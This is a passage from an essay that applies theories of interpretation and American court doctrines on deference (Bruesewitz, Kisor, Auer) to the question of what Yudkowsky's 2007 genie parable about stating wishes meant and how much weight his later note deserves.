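Hypothetical intentionalists take a middle position. They hold that a text means what a suitable audience would most reasonably think the author intended, given what was public when the text appeared. On this view, the manager's email means Tuesday because her staff know about the festival, even if she has since forgotten writing it.

In William Tolhurst's 1979 version of hypothetical intentionalism, the relevant reader is a member of the audience the author was writing for. Jerrold Levinson later preferred an ideal reader who also knows the author's earlier public work and the tradition behind it. Other versions differ so much that the survey *Hypothetical Intentionalism* recommends speaking of the theory in the plural.

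How the parable is understood depends on the choice of audience. Yudkowsky was writing for people who followed his posts. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which he had published earlier that month, sketches a decision-maker with separate parts for its probabilities and utilities. Regular readers could have used this sketch to understand his remark that a safe genie must share its owner's values, but Eric, who found the parable without knowing that its author worked on AI, could not. Levinson's ideal reader would know still more, including Yudkowsky's exchange with Shane Legg about accurate models of human morality, if that was public by then.

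Levinson made an exception for what kind of work something is, such as a poem or a piece of satire, and let the author's actual intention settle that. Part of Yudkowsky's note concerns the kind of work, since he says that the example isn't literally about an AI. Levinson could accept Yudkowsky's word that the story is an illustration of a task and not a forecast about machines, without letting him settle what the illustration means.

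The main objection is that a best guess is only useful if it aims at the truth. Suppose somebody found a private email from November 2007 in which Yudkowsky explained what he was trying to say, and it showed that the best guess was wrong. A reader following Levinson would have to ignore the email because it wasn't public, and keep defending the guess. Levinson could reply that people who publish invite the public to judge their work by what is public. This reply works better for published arguments than for private letters. Similarly, we hold people to what they led others to believe they were promising, whatever they were privately thinking.

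### A description the author could have accepted

Historians of political thought have to interpret authors who can't answer questions. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, Skinner (1969) proposed that historians may not claim an author meant something that the author could never have accepted as a correct description of what they meant. For example, some scholars had credited the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua with a view on the separation of powers, a doctrine that others worked out long after his death. Marsilius couldn't have accepted this description because he didn't have the idea.

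Under Skinner's principle, Yudkowsky's critics can't say that in 2007 he was putting forward a thesis about "outer alignment", but they can say that he was describing how hard it is to state a goal, a description he would have understood. Skinner also thought it was a mistake to say that writers failed to do something unless they could have been trying to do it. So it is unfair to criticize the parable for not separating what a genie knows from what it wants, unless Yudkowsky had set out to do that there.

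The same principle applies to people who defend an author. The wiki editors wrote that the "originally intended lesson" of the 2003 paperclip example was about inner alignment, a term that didn't exist in 2003. Under this principle, they would have to state the claim in words that Yudkowsky could have used then.

None of this gives authors a veto over how others read them, because the test is what the author could have accepted at the time, with the ideas then available. People may later reject a description they would once have agreed to. Skinner allowed that an observer can sometimes explain people's behaviour better than they can themselves. He also warned that people's thinking may be inconsistent, and that historians invent a "mythology" when they force a writer's remarks into a tidy system. In 2023 Yudkowsky assumed that any reading of his essays that contradicted his remembered views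 must be wrong, but Skinner's warning suggests that the reader may be right and the texts may be inconsistent.

The principle is weakest when the true description is unflattering. Someone who exaggerated to win an argument may never agree that they exaggerated.

### Two rules from American courts

Judges also have to decide what to do when somebody explains an old text after a dispute has begun. One of their rules appears in the Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a vaccination in 1992, and her parents sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design. A 1986 law protected manufacturers from suits over "unavoidable" side effects, and the Court had to decide whether people could still sue by arguing that a better design would have avoided the side effects. Two dissenting justices relied partly on a committee report that favoured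 the parents' reading, but a later Congress had produced that report in 1987, while passing a tax to fund the law's compensation scheme.

The majority refused to consider the report. Justice Antonin Scalia called legislative history written after a law passes "a contradiction in terms". He said the people who wrote the report weren't necessarily those who had voted for the law, and that even the same people might have held different views earlier. The second objection applies to Yudkowsky, but the first doesn't, because he wrote both the parable and the note. Scalia also noted that nobody who voted in 1986 could have learned anything from a report that didn't exist yet. The parable's first readers didn't have the note either, so it can't show what they should have understood, though it may still show what Yudkowsky meant.

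The 1987 report's date counted against it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, relied on a different committee report from 1986 that explained the law before it passed. Courts are similarly wary when individual legislators say years later what they had intended.

Courts are more generous to government agencies. In the Supreme Court case *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability payments backdated to his first application in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs could backdate them if it had overlooked "relevant" service records. Kisor produced records confirming that he had been in a particular battle. The department answered that they weren't relevant, because it had turned him down for lack of a diagnosis and had never doubted that he was there. A lower court found both readings reasonable and accepted the department's because the department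 had written the rule.

Justice Elena Kagan defended this practice by noting that if you don't know what an email means, you would probably ask the person who sent it. She applied the same reasoning to rules, writing, "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." Only three other justices joined that part of her opinion. She admitted that the argument is weaker when the author never thought about the problem or when much time has passed, and the note came seventeen years after the parable.

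A majority kept the practice but set conditions on it. It sent Kisor's case back because the lower court had given up too quickly on working out the rule for itself. The majority wrote these conditions for agencies, but most of them make sense for an essayist too.

| Courts defer to an agency's reading only if | Would Yudkowsky's note qualify? |
|---|---|
| The rule is still ambiguous after a judge has studied its text, structure, history and purpose | Yes on whether complexity concerns wanting or predicting; no on whether the essay is about stating a wish |
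| The reading is reasonable | Yes |
| It is the agency's official position | Yes; he signed it |
| It draws on the agency's expertise | Doubtful; a parable needs little technical knowledge |
| It is a fair and considered judgement, not a rationalisation produced afterwards to defend past conduct | Doubtful; he wrote it to answer critics |
| It doesn't unfairly surprise people who relied on the rule | Mostly; Bensinger had said similar things about superintelligence in 2013 |

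The ban on after-the-fact rationalisation has an exception. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted a reading that an agency first gave in a legal brief. The agency wasn't a party to the case and had filed the brief only because the Court asked for its view, so the justices saw no reason to doubt that it meant what it said. For the same reason, an author's reply to a curious stranger, given before anyone had a stake in the answer, deserves more trust than a note to critics.

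When an agency doesn't meet these conditions, judges still give its reading as much weight as its reasoning justifies, as they would anyone else's. Yudkowsky can likewise persuade a reader in his note by pointing to the words of the essay, even if his authorship adds little weight.

### Why judges have to choose

American judges disagree about how much deference agencies should get. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wanted courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own rules in Kisor's case, complained of a "systematic judicial bias" towards the government, according to Reason's *A new Supreme Court case tests the limits of judicial deference to federal agencies* (2026). In 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. Squitieri's *Auer after Loper Bright* describes one reading of that decision under which agencies also lose deference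 over their own rules, and another that is more technical.

In October 2026 the justices heard a related case, *Beaird v. United States*. Kendrick Beaird's gun had a magazine that held 17 rounds. The sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a "large capacity" magazine but don't say how large that is. The commission that writes the guidelines says in its commentary that anything over 15 rounds counts. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that some justices wondered whether thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences if judges no longer had to follow such commentary. That is a reasonable concern for a court, but it has no bearing on what the people who wrote "large capacity" meant by it.

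Courts need one authoritative answer because they have to decide whether Kisor gets his back payments, and judges across the country should treat the next veteran the same way. Congress also gives agencies the power to make rules and fill gaps in them, which is much of the reason courts defer to agencies. Nobody has given Yudkowsky power over what his readers believe, so his claim to deference is weaker than an agency's. But listening to him is less dangerous, because a reader who accepts his note doesn't change the law.

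Historians can call a reading 60% likely without settling the question. They don't have to exclude an author's late statement altogether, because they can weigh it by how much more likely the author would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. *Meaning and Intention* defends the view that historical meanings are always meanings for someone in particular. On that view, the parable could mean one thing to Yudkowsky and another to Eric, and a historian could report both without choosing between them.

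### The parable under each view

These positions differ on two questions about the parable. The first is whether it is about the difficulty of stating a wish, which the note leaves out. The second is whether, as the note claims, its point about complexity concerns what a machine wants rather than what it can predict.

| Position | About stating a wish? | About wanting and not predicting? | What the note counts for |
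|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | Yes | Possibly, if he meant this in 2007 and the words can convey it | Testimony about 2007 |
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | Yes | Unsettled; the words support wanting but leave prediction open | Only what a reader can confirm in the essay |
| Barthes | One reading among many | One reading among many | No special authority |
| Tolhurst | Yes | Plausible to regular readers in 2007 | Nothing; they couldn't have seen it |
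| Levinson | Yes | More plausible, given his other public writing | Helps to settle what kind of text it is |
| Skinner's principle | A permissible description | A permissible description | Evidence, but no veto |
| The *Bruesewitz* rule | Yes | Unsettled | Nothing |
| The *Kisor* rule | Yes | Unsettled | As much as its reasoning earns |

No one in the table gives Yudkowsky grounds to deny that the essay deals with the difficulty of stating a wish. Even Hirsch, who defers most to authors, would find it hard to believe that Yudkowsky wrote pages about failed wishes unintentionally. Critics can therefore say that the parable deals with specification without relying on a theory that ignores the author.

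The positions differ much more over prediction, and the right one to use depends on the accusation. If critics say that Yudkowsky is misreporting his past beliefs, the test is what he had in mind, and his own account is relevant evidence. If they say that events have refuted an argument he published, the test is what readers could reasonably take him to be claiming. He could be truthful about his past beliefs and still be responsible for the argument as readers could reasonably understand it. Similarly, the manager who typed the wrong day can truthfully say that she meant Tuesday, but she shouldn't dock the new employee's pay for staying at home on Monday.
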